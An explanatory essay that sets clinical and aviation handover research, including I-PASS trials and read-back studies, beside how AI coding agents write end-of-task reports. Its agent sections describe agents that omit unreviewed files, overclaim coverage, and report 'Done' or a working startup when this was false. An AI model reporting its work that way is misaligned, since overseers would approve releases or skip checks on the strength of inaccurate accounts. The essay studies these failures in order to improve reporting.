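# Handover and change-reporting practices in engineering and medicine as precedents for reports by AI agents

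## Handovers, change records and the reports AI agents write

A handover passes unfinished work, with information and responsibility, from one person or system to another. Nurses, refinery operators and aircraft mechanics hand over work at the end of a shift, usually with a written record of what they did and what remains. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by editing files or running commands. They now write a similar account of their work when they stop, for whoever comes next.

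That account can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent judges whether a company should release a new version of its payments service. The agent has 221 files of code to review and must deliver a one-page go or no-go verdict. The researchers planted defects deep in the code, including a function that takes a batch of accounts but checks the user's authorisation for only the first. Suppose the agent never opens the file containing that function. It recommends release and lists some small problems from the files it read, but doesn't mention that it left others unread. The manager who receives the page now believes the batch function passed review, and sees no reason to ask anyone to look at it before the release.

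### Handover, change record, deviation

American clinicians call a handover a "handoff". *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses a definition in which "authority and responsibility" pass along with the information. Once the day doctor has handed over, the night doctor must act on a blood result that comes in at two in the morning, even if nobody mentioned that it was due. The person who hands over the work is the giver, and the person who takes it on is the receiver.

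A change record is a written account of who changed what and why, and what someone must still check or restore. It need not accompany a handover. A technician who bypasses an alarm for an hour should write one even if they will switch the alarm back on themselves.

A deviation is anything done differently from the instruction, plan or procedure. Skipping a step counts, and so does filling a hole in the instructions with an assumption. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, turned part of this idea into a number for coding agents. They sort every planned step and every executed action into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, and find the longest sequence of types that occurs in both lists in the same order, gaps allowed. Write P for the plan, L for the log of actions, LCS for the length of that shared sequence and |P| for the number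 of planned steps. Then

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

An agent that planned to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only read and edited, scores 1/3 because it missed one of three planned steps. The measure is coarse. An agent that edits the wrong file can still score zero, because only the type of action has to match the plan, and extra actions don't raise the score (they are counted separately). A high score doesn't necessarily mean bad work, since a sensible agent drops a plan that turns out to be wrong, but deviations do harm when the receiver isn't told about them.

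### The two jobs of a record

Documents like these inform the next person, who has to know the state of the work before adding to it. They can also trigger a check that would not otherwise happen.

On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, a programmer who wants others to accept a set of changes opens a pull request. If the changes affect code that has a designated owner, GitHub automatically requests a review from that owner, unless the pull request is still a draft. The owner gets the request even if the programmer's description is sloppy. A careful explanation in a chat message informs whoever reads it but doesn't trigger a review request.

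Most records have no such mechanism behind them, so a person has to read the line and act on it. In the payments case, one sentence from the agent naming the folders it had not opened would have corrected the manager's understanding of the review and given the manager a specific task to assign.

### Preparation, exchange, cross-checking

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides a handover into three parts. First, the outgoing staff prepare. Then the outgoing and incoming staff exchange the information that matters for the task. Finally, the incoming staff cross-check that information as they assume responsibility, so that nobody takes over a job purely on someone else's word.

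HSE says handovers should be face to face and two-way, both spoken and written, and based on what incoming staff need to know. According to HSE, most of the accidents that followed failed communication at shift change involved planned maintenance. It also advises organisations to finish maintenance within one shift where they can, so that no handover is needed.

In this scheme, an agent's final report amounts to the preparation and half of the exchange. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task, do not follow the steps in between, and come back to a report. The developer then decides how to cross-check the report, if at all.

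A handover includes read-back, in which the receiver repeats or summarises the message so that the giver can correct it. I-PASS, a handover scheme for hospitals, calls this "synthesis by receiver". The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* (2011) explains that the sender needs feedback to know that the message arrived and that the other person understood it.

Read-back and cross-checking catch different errors. If the manager had answered "so you went through all 221 files", the agent could have corrected the misunderstanding. But when the person giving the report is wrong about the facts, an accurate read-back repeats the error and leaves both parties more confident in it. Catching that kind of error requires a cross-check, in which someone looks at the valve or opens the file.

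### Omission and false claim

A report can mislead by leaving out something the giver did or skipped, or by stating something that never happened. Smyth and colleagues score the two separately. Among reviews that left at least one file untouched, they label a report an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if it didn't mention the gap, and an overclaim if it claimed to have read files in full when at least one of them was untouched. Their standard is lenient, counting a file as touched if a single line unique to it appears anywhere in the output of the agent's tools. Because their prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped the review, brevity doesn't excuse an omission.

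False claims and omissions need different checks. A reader can test a claim by looking for its support, such as the test output when the agent wrote that the tests passed. An omission gives the reader no sentence to start from. The log of the agent's actions isn't enough on its own either, because a skipped step leaves no entry. To find what is missing, somebody has to compare the log with the instruction or the procedure.

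Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. This matters when training or grading agents, because an agent can avoid penalties by writing less.

### What agents write, and for whom

Many of these agents write software, and their reports take forms that programmers already used. A diff is the exact line-by-line difference between two versions of a set of files. A commit is one saved change to the code. According to the glossary of the Dr. Eberle Zentrum, a digital-skills centre at the University of Tübingen, it records what changed, when and by whom, with a message describing why. Software fills in everything except the message. A pull request is a request for others to accept a set of such changes, submitted with a description.

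A diff includes every edit because a program computes it from the files. It does not show what left no mark in the files, such as whether the tests ran, what the agent assumed, or which part of the request it gave up on. For these, the reader depends on the agent's report, and agents sometimes misstate their changes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this inaccurate self-reporting.

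A session is one continuous run of an agent. In a new session, the agent has only the information that someone gives it or that it can read. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, states that each session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, although the agent can save notes for itself and users can leave standing instructions in a file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count three records from a session: the plan the agent stated, the log of its actions, and the final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software keeps the log, so the log can be used to check the other two.

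| What the agent writes | What it covers | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message | One saved change to the code | Reviewers, and anyone who later wonders why a line looks as it does |
| Pull-request description | A set of changes the agent wants others to accept | The reviewer who decides whether to accept them |
| End-of-task report | The whole task | The person who set the task, and sometimes an automated grader |
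| Progress notes | Work so far and next steps | The next session |
| Summary from a subagent | A part of the task that one agent delegated to another | The agent that delegated it, which may pass the claims on to the user |

The reader of an agent's report is often another agent. Anthropic describes a system in which one agent plans an application, another builds it and a third tests it. To communicate, one agent writes a file, and another reads it and responds.

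In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to deliver merged changes to an existing pull request. It merged them, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the server and reported only "Done". The report was false because the agent had pushed to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

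For another case, the same researchers drafted the report that the agent could have written. The agent had tested a plugin against a stand-in for OpenCode, the program it was meant to run in, and had then assured the user that it would start normally. The researchers' version describes the test and the condition under which it passed, and ends: "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The agent still gets credit for the work it did, and the last sentence serves as an instruction to check the startup.

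### How to tell whether a reporting practice works

A before-and-after study of a new handover form or rule compares results before and after it is introduced, with no group that goes without it. If something else changes during the same period, its effect can look like an effect of the form or rule. Suppose errors fall all year at six hospitals because all six are installing electronic prescribing, and one of them introduces a new handover form in July. That hospital will record fewer errors after July than before, and the form will seem to be the cause even if nobody reads it. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* calls this the "rising tide". One remedy it proposes is to check whether the same improvement occurred at places outside the study.

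A stepped-wedge trial includes that comparison by design. Every site starts without the practice and ends with it, but the sites adopt it at different times, in random order. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019) explain in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* that sites switch in one direction only. In the imaginary example, two hospitals would take up the form in April, two in July and two in October. In August, four hospitals have the form and two do not. The general improvement affects all six, so if the form does nothing, the two groups will look alike.

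Drawing lots stops the keenest sites from adopting the form first, which would mix up their enthusiasm with the form's effect. In *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) discuss a study whose investigators considered randomising hospital wards but decided against it on ethical and logistical grounds. Hargreaves and colleagues think randomisation rules out systematically biased allocation and makes the study more transparent.

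With this design, the statistical model still has to account for calendar time. Observations without the practice come, on average, from earlier dates than observations with it, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* notes. An analyst who pools all the months without the practice and compares them with all the months with it therefore cannot separate its effect from other changes over time, as in a before-and-after study.

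Reviewers treat the two designs very differently. AHRQ rated the risk of bias in before-and-after studies of handovers as high, even when they did well on its checklist, because the design itself is limited. Randomised trials also have limits. Hospitals usually introduce a handover form along with training and other measures, so a stepped-wedge trial of the whole package cannot show how much the form contributed.

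Researchers may measure whether staff completed a form, whether the receiver understood the report, or whether the outcome improved. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next, because a receiver can misunderstand a complete form, or understand a report perfectly and still be unable to prevent the harm.

Part of this is easier with agents, because researchers can give the same task to the same model many times and vary a single sentence of the instructions. Smyth and colleagues did this to study whether agents should delegate to subagents. They kept files and prompts identical except for the instruction on delegation, and did twenty runs for each combination of model, task and condition. The same method could measure how an instruction to list every skipped step changes agents' reports. Finding out whether the people who read those reports make better decisions would mean studying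 workplaces, where the old difficulty returns. If a company tells its agents in March to list their deviations and moves to a newer model in April, a before-and-after comparison can't show which change made the difference.

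## What givers leave out and receivers miss

Researchers need a second account of the same events to measure what a report or conversation leaves out. They have filmed operations, listened to tapes of air-traffic radio, and questioned the two sides of a handover separately. Most of these studies are small and several use invented patients, but they consistently show that a great deal goes missing and that the people involved often don't notice.

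### What surgeons write down

Doctors who treat a patient after an operation depend on the surgeon's written report to know what happened during it. In 2016 and 2017, surgeons at three Dutch hospitals also filmed short clips of the key steps in 113 keyhole operations for bowel cancer. Reviewers checked the clips and reports against one list of steps, such as securing the blood vessels and rejoining the bowel. A step counted as adequate only if the clip or text met set requirements.

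The written reports adequately described 58% of the steps on average, and the video clips showed 79%. Out of 1,213 steps, 322 were clear on the video but missing or poorly described in the report. Another 80 appeared in the report but not on the video. Omissions and poor descriptions were about four times as common as possible false claims. Many of those 80 steps may have been performed, since the surgeons decided when to start and stop filming.

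Having the list of steps hardly changed what these surgeons wrote. Reports from 113 similar operations before the filming began covered 52.5% of the steps, and the small difference could be chance. The older reports were weakest on freeing and removing the diseased bowel, which is the point of the operation, and adequately described only 35% of those steps. Ticking boxes didn't solve the problem either. On the form, 97 steps were ticked as filmed, but reviewers found no adequate footage of them.

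Complications were about as common with the filming (43% of patients) as before it (40%). The researchers chose the sample size to detect a change in documentation, so these rates are weak evidence about whether better records help patients.

### What doctors and nurses say

Spoken handovers have similar gaps. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analysed a simulated Friday-evening shift at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Thirty doctors each received a scripted handover of four patients, answered a nurse's calls, some about two new patients, and then handed all six over to a researcher playing a colleague. Three senior doctors agreed on what each handover should contain.

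On average, the participants passed on 52% of the information on the experts' list, with individuals ranging from 16% to 68%. More than 60% of what they said wasn't on the list. Half of the participants were supervisors, who did no better than the junior doctors despite having an average of 6.5 more years of experience.

The experts' list is itself an opinion, and Huber and colleagues cite earlier work in which individual experts' answers differed widely from a group's consensus. A doctor who left something out may therefore have judged it unimportant, but that is harder to believe when the omission is a warning about what might go wrong overnight. The experts included such warnings for five of the eight cases. In two of those, at least 72% of the doctors also gave one, but in the other three only 27 to 36% did.

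Reime, Tangvik and colleagues (2024), in *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication*, observed 25 real handovers from intensive-care nurses to general-ward nurses in Norway and scored them against 26 items. Every nurse gave the reason for admission, and 22 listed the important medicines. Only 11 mentioned pain, 10 mentioned infection or isolation, and one mentioned allergies.

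The list asked for allergies only "if relevant", and perhaps most of these patients had none. But a ward nurse who hears nothing about allergies can't tell whether the patient has none or a colleague forgot to mention them. A brief "no known allergies" would remove the doubt.

The hospital then taught its nurses a standard structure for handovers, with half-hour lessons, posters and pocket cards. In 25 later handovers, Reime and colleagues found no significant improvement on any of the 26 items, though the nurses followed a clearer order. With so few handovers, the researchers could easily have missed a real improvement.

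### What the receiver takes in

A receiver may not take in a fact even when the giver mentions it. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, tested this with interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, at a children's hospital in Chicago. The interns had good conditions for handovers, talking for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room with more experienced doctors supervising, according to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010).

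After the handover, the researchers asked the giver to predict what the receiver would name as the most important information about each patient, and the reasons behind it, and then asked the receiver. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients, and the giver and receiver, both interns, could consult the written handover during them. In 60% of cases, the most important piece of information had not got through, although the giver believed it had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, such as why a patient was taking a particular drug. They still rated the quality of their handovers highly.

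The 60% may include receivers who heard the fact but ranked it lower, because the researchers asked them for the most important things they had been told. That is still a kind of failure, since a doctor who thinks a fact is unimportant is unlikely to act on it overnight. The study also took place in a single hospital, and the researchers did only 59% of the interviews they could have done.

Receivers picked up 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of plain facts. For example, "His sodium has been drifting down" is a plain fact, while "Check his sodium at ten, and call the senior doctor if it has fallen again" tells the receiver what to do about it. The comparison doesn't prove that receivers will remember a fact better if it is reworded as a task, since givers may already use tasks for the things that matter most. But the missing warnings in Geneva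 seem more serious given that the Chicago interns took in that kind of advice best.

### Down a chain of receivers

Patients who stay for several days go through many handovers, and losses can build up. *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (Pothier et al., 2005) tracked information about 12 simulated patients through five consecutive handovers. When the nurses only talked, they lost all of it after three handovers. When they took notes, 31% was still correct after the fifth. When they talked and handed over a typed sheet, they lost very little.

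*An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra et al., 2007) describes a similar experiment with doctors. After five handovers, 2.5% of the information survived when the doctors only spoke, 85.5% when they took notes and 99% when they used a printed sheet.

A modest loss at each handover is enough to produce results like these. If each handover preserves a fraction r of the information, rⁿ remains after n handovers. The nurses' 31% after five handovers corresponds to r ≈ 0.79, or a loss of about a fifth each time, and two colleagues might well consider a handover with that loss a good one.

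These experiments were small, and the gap between 31% and 85.5% for note-taking suggests that the results depend heavily on who takes the notes. In practice, clinicians can also find out some of what they weren't told by examining the patient. The printed sheet did so well partly because the researchers had already put all the information on it. On a ward, someone has to write that sheet, and the Dutch operation reports show that even skilled authors can leave out a lot.

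### When receivers repeat the message

Pilots have read back air traffic controllers' instructions for decades, and tapes of routine radio traffic show how often controllers catch a mistake in the readback. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers 47 hours of tape from aircraft cruising between airports. A later study for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, covered control towers, which handle take-offs and landings. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) followed with 48 hours of tape from the controllers who guide aircraft into and out of the airspace around airports.

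| Type of control | Source | Instructions | Read-back errors | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route | Cardosi | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Tower | FAA | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach and departure | Cardosi and colleagues | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |

Pilots made errors in fewer than 1% of read-backs, but across the three studies controllers missed 42 of the 127 errors, or a third. That leaves about two uncorrected errors for every thousand instructions. The percentages for the individual studies are uncertain. The tower tapes contained only 19 errors, so the true share that tower controllers miss could plausibly be between about 16% and 62%.

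In one exchange from the 1996 study, a controller told a pilot to fly a heading of 310 degrees and slow down to 210 knots. The pilot swapped the two numbers when repeating them, and the controller didn't notice. Controllers missed 16 of 29 errors in headings but only 3 of 14 in altitudes, perhaps because they assign the same altitudes repeatedly. "We are predisposed to hear what we expect to hear," Cardosi and colleagues write. A controller who has just said "310" expects to hear it back, and may already be thinking about the next aircraft.

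In the same study, long messages, those with four or more pieces of information, accounted for 26% of the read-backs but 51% of the errors. Cardosi suggests that two short messages may work better than one long one for aircraft en route.

Read-back can expose a misunderstanding only if the receiver repeats enough of the message. Pilots talking to control towers answered about a third of messages with only "roger", a microphone click or a similar acknowledgement, so the recordings could not show whether they had misunderstood. A correct read-back also doesn't guarantee correct action, as when one pilot repeated a radio frequency perfectly and then dialled the wrong one.

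Controllers can now send some instructions as text, which removes the errors of speaking and hearing and lets the pilot reread the message. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* that a controller can still send the wrong instruction by accident and a pilot can misread the right one.

Most of the 30 doctors in Geneva had no training in handovers. All of them asked questions about the patients they were taking on, but only one read back a summary of what they had heard, and for only one patient. Hospital schemes such as I-PASS are designed to make that summary routine.

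### Why the giver doesn't notice

Chang and colleagues explain their result with research showing that speakers in ordinary conversation overestimate how well others understand them. Speakers know what they mean and find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Vineet Arora, one of the researchers, says in *Problems with handoffs*, an article in Today's Hospitalist, "We use vague language and assume people know what we're talking about."

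Suppose an intern has spent the night with a child who twice stopped breathing for a few seconds. In the morning she tells her colleague to "keep an eye on her breathing". She means those two episodes, but he hears a routine phrase that people use about many children on the ward. She can't find the omission just by rereading her note, because she remembers the episodes and the note will seem clear to her.

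She probably won't hear about it afterwards either. Nobody will learn that the warning failed if the child has a quiet day, and even if the child gets worse, the intern will be at home and her colleague may never realise she meant to tell him more. In *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians, only 41% said they often or always got an immediate acknowledgement when they handed over a patient. The most common response was "thank you", which shows that the receiver was listening but not what they understood.

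This lack of feedback may be why the Geneva supervisors did no better than their juniors. People don't learn much from years of practice if they rarely find out which attempts failed. Huber and colleagues offer the alternative explanation that experienced doctors leave more unsaid. They also note that the hospital did not teach its residents medical communication.

This also means that hospitals can't rely on staff ratings to tell whether handovers work. In Chicago, givers and receivers were both satisfied, so asking them only how the handover went would have revealed no problem.

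### The claim about 80% of errors

Articles on handovers often cite the statistic that miscommunication causes 80% of serious medical errors, but the wording varies. Huber and colleagues write in the same paper that miscommunication accounts for "up to 80% of preventable medical errors" and that poor handovers are responsible for 80% of serious ones. Reime and colleagues cite the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, for the claim that 80% of adverse events involve miscommunication during handovers.

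These statements aren't equivalent. An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care, and it is preventable if it resulted from an error. Many errors harm nobody, and some adverse events, such as an allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen, involve no error. Miscommunication can also be involved in an error without causing it. Both papers give the figure as background, without explaining how many cases were examined or how they were judged. Without those details, the figure supports no more than the Joint Commission's view that miscommunication plays a part in most serious failures of care.

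Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it wouldn't mean that better communication could prevent 80% of errors, because miscommunication is also common when nothing goes wrong. Imagine 1,000 handovers in which something important fails to get through 600 times, roughly the Chicago rate. Suppose 100 errors follow, 80 after those 600 handovers and 20 after the other 400. Errors then follow 5% of the good handovers. If all 1,000 had been good, and nothing else differed between the two groups, there would still have been about 50 errors, so perfect communication would have prevented about half.

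The Joint Commission has also reported, from malpractice claims, that communication failures in American hospitals were at least partly responsible for 30% of all claims and more than 1,700 deaths over five years. AHRQ repeats these figures. They at least refer to a definite set of cases, but they cover every kind of communication failure, not just those in handovers, and "at least partly" leaves open how much each failure mattered. They can't confirm or refute the 80%, because a claim is not the same as an error.

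Malpractice claims are also a skewed sample, since they arise only when somebody believes that care harmed a patient and takes action. The Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* makes the same objection to relying on aviation incident reports, which count "only the cases in which something went awry", so its researchers also listened to ordinary traffic. Nobody can work out from malpractice claims alone how often a doctor fails to pass on a vital fact and the patient is fine.

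## I-PASS: a structured handover for hospital shifts

Doctors in training learn a standard way to take a patient's history and to present a case on the morning round. In the late 2000s two American paediatricians, Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer, noticed that handovers at shift changes had almost no such structure. They created I-PASS to provide that structure, according to Harvard Medical School. The name is a mnemonic for the five parts of a handover, and the full programme also includes training, observation and a publicity campaign.

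Hospitals in the developers' studies recorded far fewer errors after adopting I-PASS. The randomised trials, which other researchers ran, have so far found no clear benefit to patients, even where doctors followed the format closely.

### One patient, handed over twice

Suppose Mr Hale, aged 71, had a hip replacement two days ago. At eight in the evening the day doctor hands him over to a night doctor who will look after 40 patients: "Bed 12 is Mr Hale, the hip. Bit sleepy, kidneys slightly off. There's a potassium to chase. He shouldn't give you any trouble."

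The facts in this are correct. But the day doctor also knows that Mr Hale is on morphine, that damaged kidneys clear it slowly, and that sleepiness can be the first sign of a dangerous build-up. The night doctor hears about a man who needs a routine blood test. In the I-PASS format, the same handover might go like this:

| Element | What the doctors say | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Mr Hale is a watcher", meaning a patient who may get worse | The night doctor seeing the sickest patients last |
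| Patient summary | "He's two days out from a hip replacement and on morphine. His kidneys are much worse than yesterday and he's been drowsy since lunch. We think the morphine is building up, so we cut the dose at four." | Treating a symptom without knowing its likely cause |
| Action list | "See him at nine and at midnight, and count his breathing. Repeat his potassium at ten." | Tasks that each doctor leaves to the other |
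| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "If he's below ten breaths a minute, stop the morphine, give the antidote and call the senior doctor." | Having to work out a plan alone at three in the morning |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor: "So the worry is morphine. I see him at nine and midnight, potassium at ten, and I call if his breathing drops below ten. He's still down for a dose at ten. Do you want him to have it?" | Misunderstandings, and gaps that the giver hasn't noticed |

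The day doctor had forgotten about the ten o'clock dose, and the night doctor found it by trying to put the plan into words.

The format also replaces "bit sleepy" with a task that has a set time and a threshold for calling for help. Chang and colleagues questioned interns in Chicago and found that they took in such tasks and advice much better than plain facts. But no format can correct a wrong diagnosis, such as a stroke mistaken for the effects of morphine.

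### Workshops, role play and posters

In the programme AHRQ describes, doctors attend a two-hour workshop, part of it on TeamSTEPPS, an American course in teamwork. They then spend an hour practising handovers in role play and simulation, and can study a computer module on their own. Senior doctors learn to teach the method, watch real handovers, score them on a form and give the juniors feedback. A campaign promotes the format around the hospital.

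The observation may matter a good deal because it gives doctors feedback they rarely get otherwise. For example, a senior doctor might say, "You didn't tell her what to do if his breathing slows."

The developers later made a more flexible version for hospitals without a research team on site. *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care* (Landrigan, 2024) describes 20-minute videos, a 90-minute workshop and a separate session for hospital leaders. Two outside doctors who had already introduced I-PASS elsewhere coached each hospital by phone every month, and each hospital received monthly data comparing it with the other hospitals.

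### SBAR, the simpler rival

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Verholen, Vogt and colleagues (2021), in *Do Digital Handover Checklists Influence the Clinical Outcome Parameters*, trace it to the US Navy. It suits a short message about one problem. If Mr Hale gets worse, a nurse might ring the night doctor and cover each part in one sentence: "Mr Hale in bed 12 is taking eight breaths a minute. He's on morphine after a hip replacement and his kidneys are failing. I think he's had too much morphine. Please come now."

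SBAR is easy to teach and fits on a pocket card, but its basic form has no step for ranking patients by how ill they are, planning for possible events, or having the receiver repeat anything back. Some variants fill part of the gap. ISBAR begins with an introduction or identification, and ISBAR3 adds read-back and risk.

Getting staff to use even this simple format is hard. Reime and colleagues observed Norwegian nurses and found that they covered no item significantly more often after learning ISBAR. A review of 28 controlled studies by Lo and colleagues (2021), which AHRQ draws on, found large gains in how closely staff followed SBAR in classroom settings, but only small to moderate gains on real wards. Ten of the studies reported clinical outcomes, but none of the ten measured whether staff had followed the format or communicated more clearly. When such a study finds no benefit, readers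 can't tell whether SBAR failed or staff didn't use it.

In the other review that AHRQ relies on, Müller and colleagues (2018) found five studies in which patient safety improved significantly, but they considered the evidence low in quality. Lazzari and Rabottini (2025), in *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover*, concluded from 29 studies that ISBAR reduces medical errors and makes patients safer. They acknowledge that almost all of these studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they covered one point in time and could show associations but not causes.

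### The developers' studies

The developers of I-PASS first tested a forerunner on two wards at Boston Children's Hospital. It used a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, and moved handovers to a quiet, private room. Over 1,255 admissions, medical errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. The doctors who judged each suspected error did not know whether it came from before or after the change.

Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues then introduced the revised programme at nine children's hospitals and reported the results for 10,740 admissions in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). They looked for errors themselves rather than waiting for staff to report them.

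| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23%, and preventable adverse events fell by 30%, or about one fewer event for every 70 admissions. The changes in the other two rows could be due to chance.

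The steady rate of non-preventable events suggests that the researchers didn't search less thoroughly in the second period, since they would then probably have found fewer events of both kinds. It doesn't rule out a general improvement in care, however, because better care for any reason would reduce only the preventable events.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The other three showed no clear decrease, and errors rose at one of them. AHRQ adds that the rates of patient falls, medication errors, procedure-related errors and hospital-acquired infections didn't change.

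The developers' next study covered 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and wards for adults. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), the share of spoken handovers with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and of written ones from 10% to 74%. Major adverse events that doctors blamed on handovers fell by 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and minor ones fell by almost the same proportion. Landrigan's final report on the grant gives a smaller fall of 42%.

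These figures for harm are much weaker evidence than those from the nine hospitals. Each month the researchers asked junior doctors to estimate how many patients had come to harm because of a problematic handover. The doctors knew that their hospital had just put months of work into better handovers, and about four in ten didn't answer. The hospitals were also keen to take part, since more than 80 had applied for the 32 places.

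Landrigan and Starmer have since founded a company that helps hospitals introduce I-PASS, and both own shares in it, as does Boston Children's Hospital. Because these shareholders could profit from favorable results, trials by people outside that group deserve particular attention.

### The randomised trials

Clinicians in eight Seattle intensive care units adopted I-PASS in a stepped-wedge trial. *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and Albirair, 2018) reports that they felt better prepared for their shifts. Patients' time in intensive care, their time on a ventilator and the number who needed a breathing tube put back did not fall significantly.

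UW Medicine's *Protocol improves ICU patient hand-offs at shift changes* reports that clinicians placed fewer orders in the two hours before morning rounds, when incoming doctors often hurry to fix what the night doctor overlooked. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the drop suggests that there was less to fix. However, fewer than a third of eligible clinicians signed up, and those who did may have cared more about handovers than their colleagues.

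The Argentine trial is the closest independent test of the developers' claim. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues introduced a Spanish version of the whole programme in six children's intensive care units, with randomly assigned start dates (*Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*). Reviewers searched 1,465 patient records for 37 possible signs of harm, such as a dose of an antidote, then judged whether care had caused the harm.

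Doctors adopted the format widely. The share of spoken handovers in which the receiver summarised what they had heard rose from 1.3% to 87.6%, and the share of written handovers that stated how ill the patient was rose from 0.7% to 94.5%. The rate of preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.74 to 1.34, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. The 30% fall in the nine hospitals lies just outside that range. Staff opinion also changed little. Before the programme, 41.5% of those surveyed agreed that important information often got lost at shift changes, and afterwards 44.8% did.

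Verholen and colleagues tested ISBAR3 in a pilot trial on seven intensive care wards in Aachen, Germany. Doctors used a tablet checklist, which was ISBAR3 in some months and a dummy list on topics such as vaccination and insurance in others. The dummy list was a control, because people may work more carefully when researchers give them something new to fill in. The doctors learned how to use the tablet but received no training in handover.

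The two lists led to similar organ-failure scores on the second day, which were the trial's main outcome, and to similar rates of death and readmission and similar lengths of stay. But doctors used ISBAR3 in only 25.4% of handovers and the dummy list in 15.8%. If a checklist prevented 30% of harm wherever doctors used it, but they used it only a quarter of the time, total harm would fall by only 7 or 8%, which a small trial could easily miss.

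AHRQ misreports one detail of this trial by describing patients' first-day organ-failure scores as better with ISBAR3. The scores were higher, which means worse. Verholen and colleagues think these patients were probably sicker on arrival, so the difference is not evidence for or against the checklist.

A fourth randomised trial in AHRQ's review, *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018), combined teaching with a fixed time and place for handovers at a Canadian hospital. AHRQ doesn't discuss it in detail because nobody has tested the same tool elsewhere.

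### Why the studies disagree

Supporters of I-PASS argue that the trials measured the wrong things. Length of stay and death depend on much besides handovers. About 8.1% of the patients in Aachen died within 30 days. If faulty handovers caused 1% of those deaths and a new format prevented half of that 1%, mortality would fall to about 8.06%, a change too small for any trial of a realistic size to detect. Intensive care staff also watch patients so closely that they may catch a mistake from a poor handover before it does harm.

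They add that some studies tested only part of the programme. That is a fair objection to the Aachen trial, which gave doctors a list without the training. And the Seattle trial did rely on coarse outcomes.

Neither objection is a reason to dismiss the Argentine trial. It included the workshop, role play, observation and campaign, and it counted preventable adverse events, one of the two main outcomes in the nine hospitals. Before the wards' official start date, receivers summarised 1.3% of handovers, so the wards had clearly not started using I-PASS early. This counts against the explanation, sometimes suggested by supporters, that wards in a trial improve before their official date and so hide the benefit.

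That result has better explanations. Jorro-Barón and colleagues planned their trial to detect a drop in preventable adverse events from 12% to 4.5%, a far larger effect than the developers had found, so it was too small to settle whether a modest benefit exists. Some units had the programme for only four months. Before it began, about three-quarters of the harm that reviewers sorted by type came from medication, procedures or hospital-acquired infections, and these problems didn't decline in the nine hospitals either. I-PASS might prevent other kinds of harm, such as a missed deterioration, that made up too little of the Argentine total for a reduction to show.

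That explanation is speculation after the fact, and sceptics have a simpler one. Nearly all the favourable results come from before-and-after studies by the people who designed the programme. Sceptics think these studies largely measured a general improvement that was happening anyway, along with the extra care staff took because they knew researchers were counting errors, and that I-PASS added less than its developers believe.

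The size of the reported effect fits that suspicion. It was 47% when doctors estimated the harm themselves, 30% when researchers looked for it in a before-and-after study, and zero in the Argentine trial, but the settings differed as well as the methods. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that surgeons' teams were still following the format much more closely 18 months later, yet readmissions and urinary infections showed no significant change. Before-and-after studies therefore don't always exaggerate a programme's benefits, though handovers might barely affect these outcomes either.

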